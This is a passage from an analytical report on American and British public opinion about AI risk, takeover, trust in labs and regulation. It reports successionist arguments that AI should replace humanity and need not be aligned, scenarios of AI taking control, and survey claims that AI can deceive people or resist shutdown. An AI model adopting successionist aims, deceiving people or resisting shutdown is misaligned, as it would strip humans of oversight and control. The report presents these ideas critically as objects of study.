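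An experiment in the same survey comes closer to measuring concern for the AI itself. Respondents imagined that in 2034 they worked at a technology company and had come to believe that its largest model might have subjective experience. One group read nothing more. A second group read that the company had no safeguards or norms to reduce the chance of the AI having painful experiences, and a third read that it had them. Everyone then said whether they supported the project. The table shows the public's answers.

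| What people read | Support the project (%) | Oppose the project (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 42 | 34 |
| No safeguards against the AI's pain | 21 | 60 |
| Safeguards against the AI's pain | 48 | 30 |

The difference between the groups with and without safeguards is a d of about 0.75, much larger than any effect on support for bans in the Corion experiments. AI researchers reacted the same way. Support was no lower among people who read about pain and safeguards than among those who read about neither, so the missing safeguards put people off, rather than the mere mention that the AI might feel pain.

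Concern for the AI is the obvious explanation, though respondents may also have assumed that a company that neglects an AI's pain neglects human safety too. A fourth version, with strong protection for people and none for the AI, would have helped to separate these explanations. The experiment also asked about support for one company's project, and a person may oppose a project without wanting a law against it.

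In an exploratory analysis of the public's answers, people who used chatbots and similar tools more often were more likely to say that an AI with subjective experience should have care, respect and legal protection, and less likely to say that it should be accountable for its actions. This was the result closest to the picture of AI as a child, because adults treat young children in roughly the same way. Frequent users were also more in favour of building such systems, less in favour of banning them and less likely to think them dangerous. If they see AI as a child, their affection may make them less keen on restrictions. However, the researchers tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

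### Good parents and bad outcomes

Neither study measured trust in labs or presented a technical argument about risk, so we can only guess how seeing AI as a child affects that trust or people's responses to such arguments. People who hold developers responsible as parents may still disagree about whether they are good parents. Someone who compares AI to a neglected child may trust labs less than someone who compares it to a gifted one.

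People who see AI as a child should find the argument about misalignment easier to follow than people who see it as a tool. Parents know that a child can learn something other than what they meant to teach. For example, a child punished for lying may learn to hide things better, and researchers worry that an AI trained with penalties could do the same. But seeing AI as a child may also be too comforting. Most children of decent parents grow up to be decent adults, partly because they are born with human emotions, including some capacity for sympathy. Nobody has shown that training gives an AI the same start, which Hinton's proposal is meant to provide.

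## AI as a successor that could take control from humans

In the successor picture, AI becomes more capable than people and ends up in charge. It might take control by force, or people might hand over decisions one by one until they can no longer take them back. In some versions humans go extinct, and in others they live comfortably under AI rule. People who fear both outcomes will want to slow or stop development, at least until someone can show that humans would stay in control.

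Not everyone dreads AI taking control from humans. Some people expect it and think nothing can prevent it, and a small but well-connected group would welcome it. Pollsters have mostly measured fear, asking about extinction, the speed of development or "superintelligence", so each result covers only some of the public's views on a takeover.

### Fear in the AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies how people regard digital minds, has asked Americans about this since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) describe the first three rounds, one in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 respondents in total. The researchers preregistered their plans, including predictions of the answers. They draw their samples from commercial survey panels and balance them to match the census on age, sex,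 region, race, education and income.

People felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI also rose, from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in late 2024 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Each round surveyed around 1,100 people, so the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about two points. The eight-point rise is therefore probably real, but either four-point step could be partly chance. The institute ran another round in 2025 (Pauketat 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*), but its February 2026 report covers trends only up to 2024.

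Whether an AI is sentient is a separate question from whether it could be a successor to humans. In one of the 2023 survey rounds, which asked about a successor more directly, 48 percent of respondents agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

These figures probably overstate the fear, for two reasons. The institute leaves out people who answer "no opinion" when it calculates agreement. If 53 people out of 100 agree, 27 disagree and 20 have no opinion, the published figure is 53/80, or 66 percent. People also tend to agree with whatever statement they see. In 2023, 71 percent agreed that they supported regulation to slow AI down, but 37 percent agreed when the question was about opposing it. The two figures add up to 108 percent, so at least eight points of agreement must come from something other than a settled opinion.

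Survey results also depend on which company supplies the respondents. In 2024 the institute put the same questions to 1,099 people from its usual panels and 1,510 from Prolific, the website that supplied respondents for the metaphor study and the experiment on drones in Nigeria. The Prolific respondents saw less risk in AI generally, and 57 percent of them supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66 percent of the usual sample. They were also more likely to have held a conversation with a robot or AI (64 percent, compared with 29 percent). But differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the gap in attitudes, so reweighting a Prolific sample would not close it. The people who supplied the 12,000 metaphors were probably less afraid of AI than Americans in general.

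### How many people expect extinction

Other pollsters have got very different answers about extinction. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, cites a YouGov poll on the subject. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

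| Poll | What people answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 48% agree |
| AIMS, 2023 | The possibility that AI will end the human race | 52% concerned |
| YouGov, March 2025 | The possibility that AI could end the human race | 37% concerned |
| Jain, June 2026 | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% say likely |

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll, found in September 2026 that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The three polls asked different questions, so the fall from 48 to 27 percent and the rise to 73 should not be read as changes of mind. AIMS asked whether people agreed with a statement, The Argument asked voters how likely extinction was, and Quinnipiac asked about concern, which people can feel about something they think improbable.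 The 27 percent is therefore a better estimate than the other two of how many Americans expect extinction, although The Argument interviewed only registered voters.

### Speed, control and superintelligence in 2026

The best recent sample comes from the AP-NORC Center, which interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49 percent said the pace was too fast and 30 percent said it was fine. The samples and wording differ, but the 15-point gap suggests that unease about the pace has grown.

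Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly, but similar shares of both parties thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. Eight in ten adults held that view, and as many said the same about protecting workers. Support for human control may reflect fear of AI as a successor, but it may also reflect a narrower concern, such as wanting judges rather than AI to decide on parole.

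The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent believed that humans would keep little or no control over it. Few polls come closer to asking whether people believe AI could take control from humans. But the survey only asked respondents to imagine that someone builds superintelligent AI, so it doesn't measure how many expect that to happen.

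Support for a legal ban may be higher still. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported it, including 72 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans, while 25 percent opposed it. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. These findings are compatible because the bill would permanently stop only superintelligence, which few people feel they need.

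### What people understand by "superintelligence"

On 29 September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", without changing the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The government now uses the same term for spam filters and for machines that could outwit all humans. Poll respondents who hear "superintelligence" may therefore think of the chatbot on their phone, or of the president, and answer with that in mind.

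This is an inference, because nobody appears to have tested whether the order changed what people understand by the word. AP-NORC finished interviewing the day before the order, and Bryson Gillette gave voters a definition, so the order probably had little effect on either poll. The word was already vague before the order. In 2023, AIMS researchers asked when the first artificial superintelligence would arrive, without defining the term, and 24 percent of respondents said it already existed.

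Defining "superintelligence" in the question probably helps. In Carpenter's survey about killer robots, the alarming label made almost no difference once people had read what the weapons do. A pollster could check by asking half a sample about "superintelligence" alone and giving the other half a definition as well. Until someone does, answers from before and after September 2026 are hard to compare when the question didn't define the term.

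### Expecting it anyway

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big labs. He expected an AI to rule people permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought superintelligence was now unstoppable and was more afraid that everyone would die. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks and had already found that many people there considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes.

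The best evidence of resignation among the public comes from a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, with detailed results in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). In the autumn of 2025, the firm described "superhuman AI" to 2,000 adults, with examples of what it could do. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should ever develop it, or not until it is safe and controllable. Sixty-seven percent thought that it would arrive, and only 23 percent thought that something would prevent it. Since 64 and 67 add up to 131, at least 31 percent of the sample must have both opposed developing it, at least until it is safe and controllable, and expected it to arrive.

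Those people were not necessarily all resigned, because some who wanted to wait for proof of safety may have expected developers to wait. But about half of the sample expected companies to build expert-level AI, the stage before superhuman AI, with minimal safeguards.

The survey gives no sign that resignation weakens support for regulation, although people who consider an outcome inevitable might see little point in a law against it. The firm also scored people on how well they knew what AI can already do. Seventy-seven percent of the high scorers expected superhuman AI to arrive, compared with 54 percent of the low scorers, yet the high scorers demanded regulation more strongly. Only an analysis of individual answers could show whether the people who most expected superhuman AI also made the strongest demands for regulation.

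### People who would welcome a successor

In September 2025 several dozen people met at the New York Academy of Sciences for an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people should want it to replace them. The journalist Sigal Samuel described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. The organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, warned him that most of this audience disagreed, though probably no other audience in the country would.

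The successionists, as Samuel calls them, argue roughly that consciousness is what gives anything moral value and that it may be extremely rare. Humans carry it for now, but AI could spread it further and have experiences better than any that people can imagine. Preserving the human species for its own sake would then be a prejudice, and it would be wrong to restrain AI or even to align it with human values. According to Samuel, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for objecting to a takeover by digital minds.

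Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his research on AI, reaches a similar position by comparing AI to a child. In a Wall Street Journal interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted such a button for the most powerful AI systems, so they evidently don't think of these systems as their children, or at least not in the way Sutton does.

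Samuel's main objection is that value is always value to someone, and people are valuable to themselves. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* argues that the successionist argument contradicts itself by treating humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that conscious beings have an important role in the universe. A successionist could reply that consciousness matters regardless of which species has it. That reply depends on AI being conscious, which nobody has established. If it isn't, handing over the world to it would extinguish the consciousness that successionists want to spread.

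Other people at the symposium hoped to merge with machines or to give rise to descendants who are no longer human. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label hides how much these groups have in common. Torres thinks many influential people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want "posthumans" to take over from our species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Musk's position is hard to place. Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Many readers took the post to mean that AI should replace people.

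Samuel writes that successionism is becoming highly influential, and people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. Attending an event is weak evidence of agreeing with its ideas, and nobody seems to have counted successionists in the labs or among the public. In the 2025 survey, only 5 percent of adults wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and most of them were probably hoping for cures and prosperity.

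### Young voters and government by AI

One poll seems to show that many young Americans would welcome rule by AI. Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 between 31 October and 2 November 2025 for the Heartland Institute, an organisation that promotes free markets. It found that 41 percent would give AI government power and 49 percent were opposed (Rasmussen Reports, *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 2025).

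Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) prints the full wording of the question. Respondents first read that advances in AI had caused some people to suggest a more influential role for it, and that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of their officials, agencies and politicians. They were then asked whether, if AI continues to improve, they would support a proposal "to take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control the majority of public policy decisions. Twenty percent strongly supported this and 21 percent somewhat supported it, while 34 percent strongly opposed it.

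Respondents had thus read only a reason to say yes. The other two questions work the same way. In one, Heartland mentioned dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court before proposing that AI determine people's rights, which 36 percent supported. In the other, it mentioned the war in Ukraine and the aim of reducing deaths before proposing that AI control the world's largest militaries, which 35 percent supported. Heartland did not ask any of the questions without its introduction, so it is impossible to know how much support the introductions added.

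The Heartland Institute was not hoping for this result. In the *Heartland/Rasmussen Poll* (2025), Donald Kendal, director of the centre that ran the survey, called it a sign of an "AI strong man mentality" and an incredibly dangerous trajectory. The centre describes its job as exposing threats to American liberty, so an alarming figure suited its purposes. Kendal also suggested that young people think existing institutions are so broken that AI could hardly do worse. If he is right, these voters were judging Congress and probably had no successor to humanity in mind. Some may have imagined AI as an impartial tool of government.

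Support for government by AI was also oddly high among self-described conservatives, at 55 percent, which was higher than among young voters as a whole. Perhaps young conservatives are especially tired of lawmakers, but some of the support may have come from people who said yes to whatever was proposed. Few people in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision even on a loan. That survey covered all ages, but its result makes it unlikely that two in five young voters would really hand all public policy over to AI.

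### Does fear lead people to demand more?

Fear of a successor and demands for strict rules seem to go together. In the 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette listed possible dangers of superhuman AI and asked whether each was a good reason not to develop it. The table shows the percentage who answered yes.

| Danger | All adults | High knowledge score | Low knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential human extinction | 66 | 79 | 48 |
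| AI becomes impossible to control | 66 | 77 | 52 |
| AI replaces human decision-making | 65 | 75 | 49 |
| Power concentrates in whoever creates it | 65 | 75 | 48 |

People who knew more about AI took every danger more seriously and wanted stricter regulation. However, the knowledge score partly measures worry. The 16 items included whether AI can already deceive people and whether it can already act to prevent its own shutdown, and Bryson Gillette counted "yes" as correct for both. Someone who expects AI to rebel would get these right without knowing anything about AI. High scorers also rated some of the benefits more highly, so they may have been paying more attention. Attention can't be the whole explanation, since high and low scorers differed by at most 17 points on any benefit of superhuman AI but by 31 points on extinction.

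On average, adults also rated extinction and the concentration of power almost equally, so the survey gives no way to tell whether support for a pause comes from fear of a successor or from dislike of the companies that might build one. Pauketat notes that models fitted to the AIMS data link perceived risk to support for both mild and strict rules. But in the experiments with the assistant Corion, making an AI more autonomous raised perceived harm without detectably raising support for bans.

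Few people treat the danger as urgent. In Jain's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25 percent thought so but did not name AI as a top issue. Roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction therefore named AI (2 out of 27), compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 out of 73). These shares are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make hardly any difference to whether people name it as a top issue.

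Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls did not reveal how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Another possibility is that many people who call extinction "likely" on a survey do not quite believe it.

Concern about AI is growing, but more because of jobs than a possible takeover. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in importance, but that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the year. Nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* also found that voters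 tended to worry more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control.

### Trust in the people who would build it

To someone who sees AI as a successor, a lab's good intentions are not enough, because a company could want to protect people and still lose control of what it built. In the 2023 AIMS survey, only 23 percent of respondents trusted the makers of large language models to put safety over profits, and only 27 percent trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. Trust in a company's control is harder for the company to improve, because kindness, openness and apologies do not demonstrate control.

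People who doubt the labs mostly look to scientists and regulators. When Bryson Gillette asked in 2025 who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and technology companies fourth. The companies came first among people with low knowledge scores and among those who wanted expert-level AI to go ahead through normal business or as fast as possible. Trust in labs is therefore associated with less worry about where AI is heading, though the survey does not establish which causes the other.

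The labs' own staff could lower that trust further. A researcher from a major AI company cheerfully told Samuel that he could accept the end of humanity, because AI has learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Nobody has asked the public what it would think of a lab that employs people with this view. The answer would be useful, since voters who accept a company's assurances about control probably assume that its employees want humans to stay in charge.

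## AI as a weapon of companies

Many people who fear AI fear its owners more than the machine itself. They think these owners will use it to take jobs, money, personal data and power from everyone else. An AI system that replaces the staff of a call centre, for example, does what its owner bought it to do, without malfunctioning or escaping anyone's control.

In the company picture, the owners of AI harm other people deliberately, or at least knowingly, whereas in the tool picture the harm comes from a fault that the maker would rather have avoided. Product standards offer little protection against knowing harm, because a program that filters job applications can pass every accuracy test and still serve only the employer. The remedies that follow from this view are taxes on AI profits, protection for workers, control over one's own data, and oversight by a body that the companies do not run.

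People who fear criminals or hostile governments also expect deliberate harm, but they may want opposite laws. Someone worried about terrorists might be glad if a few well-guarded companies kept the most powerful models to themselves, which someone worried about the companies would consider the worst possible outcome.

### Harm by humans and harm by companies

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

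Not all of the 52 percent fear companies, because "humans" also covers scammers, terrorists, armies and vengeful former partners. *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion by the firms Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, asked people about 14 risks of AI in December 2025. It found that 51 percent were "extremely" concerned about deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings), which are as likely to make people think of a fraudster as of a company. Some of the 33 percent may also blame companies, since somebody has to build and release an autonomous agent.

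Concentrated power is also not people's top worry about AI. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) ranked the American public's hopes and fears for AI, and preventing AI from centralising power in a few hands came ninth, three places below preventing it from destroying humanity.

Quinnipiac also found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The other 14 percent did not support this, so the supporters must have included at least 19 of the 33 percent who feared AI agents more and at least 38 of the 52 percent who feared humans more. Most people in both groups therefore wanted standards, though they may have had different ones in mind. On the pace of development, 30 percent thought companies should stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

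### How many people distrust the companies

In the same poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Forty-five percent had none, and 3 percent had a lot.

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults from a nationally representative panel, conducted in October 2026. Seventy-one percent did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society when they develop data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Fifty-nine percent had no trust at all in the national government on the same issue. Seventy-six percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. Daily users of AI were almost as likely to think so (73 percent) as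 people who never used it (76 percent).

Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust a key predictor of wanting regulation. This may be right, but their article shows only that distrust and support for regulation are both common, and does not compare people who distrust the companies with people who trust them. Data centres also need land, water and electricity, so a person may distrust a company over a planned building nearby without having any theory about AI. This could be one reason why 71 percent had no trust at all in the USC survey, compared with 45 percent in Quinnipiac's.

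In November, YouGov asked Americans about the leaders of major AI companies in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026). The words "in general" cover honesty, competence and motives. Someone who thinks these leaders tell the truth about their products but would sacrifice jobs for profit has no obvious answer. The USC question, which specifies society's best interest, is closer to what trust in labs means, but it is limited to data centres.

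Distrust also extends to individual leaders. *AI has failed to win people's trust* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a CNBC and Generation Lab poll that asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine AI industry leaders to act responsibly. A majority distrusted each leader, from Satya Nadella of Microsoft (65 percent) to Alex Karp of the data analysis company Palantir (81 percent). According to TechSpot, the respondents were all young, so the figures do not describe the whole public.

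Distrust of AI companies seems to have been high for as long as pollsters have asked about it, and it has not risen in step with concern about the pace of AI. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, includes an August 2023 poll in which 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Pew's figures on confidence in companies did not change between 2024 and 2026.

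People who distrust AI companies can still like their products. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Americans associated AI companies most positively with access to information and scientific research, and less positively with sincerity about limiting harm or openness about risks.

### Reasons people give

In all five *UK Compass* focus groups, the conversation returned to who would benefit from AI. One participant, Mira, answered, "Not us. Just the billionaires." Kirstie, a parent in the East Midlands, thought companies would make ordinary people depend on the technology, then cut corners, stop paying salaries and make more money. In her theory, companies cause the harm for profit, and the AI has no wishes of its own.

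Some participants saw AI behind everyday events. Dionne, a jobseeker, received a rejection before she had finished submitting her application and concluded that AI must have done it. Before a moderator had finished describing insurers using AI to set individual prices, everyone in the room believed it was already happening. Sophie, a youth worker, advised the others to search for holidays in a browser's private mode because she believed the company would otherwise use what it knew about them to raise the price. Like the home computer users in Wash's study, she had a theory of a hidden opponent and a rule for protecting herself. Whether or not the rule works, it shows that her theory affects what she does.

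In the United States, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) collected recorded answers from 1,087 adults in March and April 2026. Most had little to say about particular companies because they could not tell them apart. Those who had opinions talked about ethics, surveillance, and whether companies put profit above the public good. A 75-year-old woman thought many companies were trying to do good things, but expected them to take shortcuts on safety because profit was their bottom line. A 39-year-old musician objected that companies use artists' work without paying and that AI takes jobs while "funneling the money upward". He blamed the companies for both, combining two complaints that Cheng and colleagues found mixed together among people who called AI a thief.

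Some people made similar complaints to YouGov's AI interviewer in April. One woman wanted strict rules from governments and a global watchdog, written without the companies because she did not trust them to ignore profit. Another believed in AI and praised its uses in medicine, but did not want "the likes of Elon Musk and Altman" to decide how her government acted, an objection that improving the product would not resolve.

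Others blame the government for letting companies have their way. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained in an interview with the Associated Press that President Trump's policy was to let companies "do whatever they want" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Like other interviews, these are poor evidence of how common this view is, because a pollster who asks about AI companies prompts people to talk about companies, and researchers choose which quotations to publish.

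### Economic populism and support for rules

People who see AI as a weapon of companies may be applying an older belief that a wealthy elite has rigged the economy against everyone else, which political scientists call economic populism. The journalist Jasmine Sun has defined "AI populism" as a worldview that treats AI as an elite political project to resist, whether or not ChatGPT is useful to the person who holds it. The blogger precariatmusings quotes this definition in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, but doubts that most people are forming a new worldview about AI, and argues that they resent AI mainly because they already resent the elite.

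The British data fit both versions. Sixty-eight percent of the *UK Compass* sample thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and 10 percent thought it would benefit working or middle-class people. But 62 percent also thought success in Britain depends more on being given opportunities than on hard work, so many already believed the system favours the well-off.

The study sorts people into six groups, or "mindsets", and reports a strong correlation between concern about AI and economic populism. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers formed the groups partly from how concerned people were and who they thought would win or lose from AI, so groups that differed on one were likely to differ on the other. A correlation across six groups can also be much stronger than the correlation across the individuals in them.

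The researchers also asked people to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. Respondents preferred reining in billionaires by 63.5 percent to 27.1. Supporters of parties that agree on little else made this choice, including 90 percent of Green voters and 55 percent of voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Conservatives were almost evenly divided. *UK Compass*, which offers strategic advice to campaigners, concludes that describing AI regulation as a check on billionaires would unite the Greens and Reform. However, neither option mentions AI. The result measures hostility to billionaires, and people who dislike them could still oppose a particular AI law.

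Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) allows a closer test because the firm asked Americans about both the economy in general and AI companies. The table shows the percentage of each group of voters who agreed with each statement. The statement about a rigged system comes from a December 2025 survey, and the others come from a March 2026 survey.

| Statement or choice | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
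|---|---|---|---|
| Things in America are rigged for the elite | 88 | 67 | 41 |
| Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if this limits technology companies' profits | 67 | 56 | 50 |
| Technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates | 64 | 55 | 46 |
| If the government protects workers from AI, tax the companies that profit most from it | 47 | 48 | 50 |

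Harris voters were 47 points more likely than Trump voters to think the system is rigged, but only 17 or 18 points more likely to favour limits on AI profits. They were no more likely to want a tax on the companies that profit most, probably because the only alternative offered was a tax on people with more than $50 million, which appealed to more of them. Evidently, many people want to restrain AI companies without believing that the whole economy is rigged. But Harris and Trump voters differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of populism. The wording also favoured helping workers, since the alternative was to let companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US".

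*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The poll was for a new organisation that Alex Bores founded after the AI industry targeted his campaign for Congress. The agreement is not surprising, because few people would side with billionaires against the public on any subject. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about, so people who resent the companies may vote on the cost of living rather than AI policy.

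Across several countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people generally preferred public authority over AI to self-regulation by companies. Elite respondents were more likely than ordinary people to prefer government to private authority, though less likely to put safety before innovation. This suggests that resentment of elites is not the main cause of the preference, since if it were, ordinary people should hold the preference more strongly. Evidently, wanting the state to regulate companies is also common among educated and well-off people who have no such resentment.

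### Who should restrain the companies

People who distrust companies need someone else to control them, but many who want stricter laws also distrust the government. In *UK Compass*, 85 percent of respondents wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but about 80 percent had little or no trust in the government's ability to control AI. The most worried of the six mindsets, the "Alarmed Populists", made up about a fifth of the population. Only 3 percent of them trusted the government on AI, yet well over 90 percent wanted stronger laws.

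One explanation is that people think the companies have captured the government. Rory, who works for the health service in Scotland, said that the Labour government's position on AI had been written by the industry it was supposed to regulate. Chioma, a policy researcher, concluded that because only the government can make rules, people have to demand that it become capable of making them, and that giving up on rules would be surrender.

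Others look for an institution outside politics. Independent regulators had the highest net favourability of any institution in the British survey, at +26. AI companies scored −24, or −33 when the question specified American ones. Part of the distrust is therefore about foreign control, which a British regulator, unlike an American one, could address.

Support for an "independent" body may partly reflect the appeal of the word. In the CNBC poll, only 36 percent of young people thought an independent expert body should set the rules for AI, while 86 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they supported independent standards. People who agree that companies need outside oversight may still disagree about who should provide it.

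### Warnings from people they distrust

Distrust of AI companies could make people either more or less receptive to warnings about AI. A person who expects companies to cut corners for profit should find it easy to believe that they will rush out a dangerous system. But the most prominent warnings often come from the companies themselves, and a suspicious listener could take them for advertising, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Some critics also argue that talk of distant catastrophe helps companies postpone regulation of the harm they do now.

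The critics' view goes back at least to 2023, when more than 350 researchers and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that critics dismissed the statement as hype and pointed to exploited labour and stolen data.

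Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59 percent of people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and 26 percent disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36 percent of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. That is about 9 percent of the whole sample (0.36 × 0.26), so fewer people than that must have mentioned suspicion of the signatories' motives, if anyone did. These answers may understate suspicion, because only people who knew that AI executives had signed could be suspicious of them, and someone could agree with the statement and still think Altman had signed it for selfish reasons.

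In the Quinnipiac poll, most Americans who distrusted AI leaders were also concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Seventy-three percent of Americans had this concern, and 74 percent had little or no trust in AI leaders. Because these add up to 147 percent, at least 47 percent must have been both concerned and distrustful, which is at least about 64 percent of those who distrusted the leaders.

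This overlap does not establish that distrust makes people more concerned. If the two attitudes were unrelated, 54 percent of people (0.73 × 0.74) would still hold both. Only a breakdown of concern by level of trust could show whether the true figure is higher. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses both attitudes to predict support for policies that slow or ban AI.

In August 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, blamed the public's dislike of AI on a much older "crisis of trust", in which people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of finding new ways to cheat them (quoted in Willison, 2026). He denied that warnings about AI's dangers, which he has given more often than most of his rivals, were the main cause. He thought an upbeat advertising campaign would not help, because most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive.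 Fortune (2026) suggested soon afterwards that his constant talk of risk might be part of the problem.

The CNBC poll gives Amodei some support. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta mostly has not, yet young people trusted them almost equally, at 30 and 29 percent. Warnings do not seem to have won Amodei much trust either, as only 24 percent trusted him, although this may be because fewer people know who he is. The three men differ in so many ways that the comparison is only suggestive. A survey experiment could show people the same warning, attributed to a lab's chief executive, a university scientist or nobody.

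People discount reassurances about AI from leaders in government and the technology industry. In a Blue Rose survey of 2,716 Americans, 56 percent distrusted these leaders' statement that AI will create productivity that benefits everyone, and 67 percent distrusted their statement that it will not cause widespread job losses. Both statements obviously serve the companies. A warning seems to serve them only to listeners who also believe that warnings are hype, and fewer people may believe that.

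People who see AI as a weapon of companies think it is dangerous because it does what its owners want. The technical argument about misalignment, in which a system pursues goals nobody intended, does not fit this picture. To them, "the AI did it" may sound like an excuse a company would make after an accident. They would probably accept that companies are racing each other and skimping on tests, but might resist the claim that careful, honest engineers could fail too.

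Actions a company takes against its own interests may persuade people more than its warnings do. When Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, some of Slingshot's respondents from both parties praised it, and a 62-year-old woman said the refusal made her more positive about Anthropic than about any other AI company. Some took the government's decision to blacklist the company as proof that Anthropic was right. But only a few of the 1,087 respondents mentioned Anthropic favourably, and most could not tell one AI company from another, so the refusal probably changed few people's minds about the industry.

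## How perceived risk and trust predict support for regulation

A person's folk theory of AI probably affects their policy views mostly through more specific beliefs. Someone who sees AI as humanity's successor will tend to rate the danger as high, and someone who sees it as a weapon of companies will tend to distrust the companies. Five studies measure perceived risk, trust or general values alongside views on regulation. They did not measure folk theories, so they can test only how these beliefs and values relate to policy views, not how folk theories shape them.

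### Trust and risk in the AIMS data

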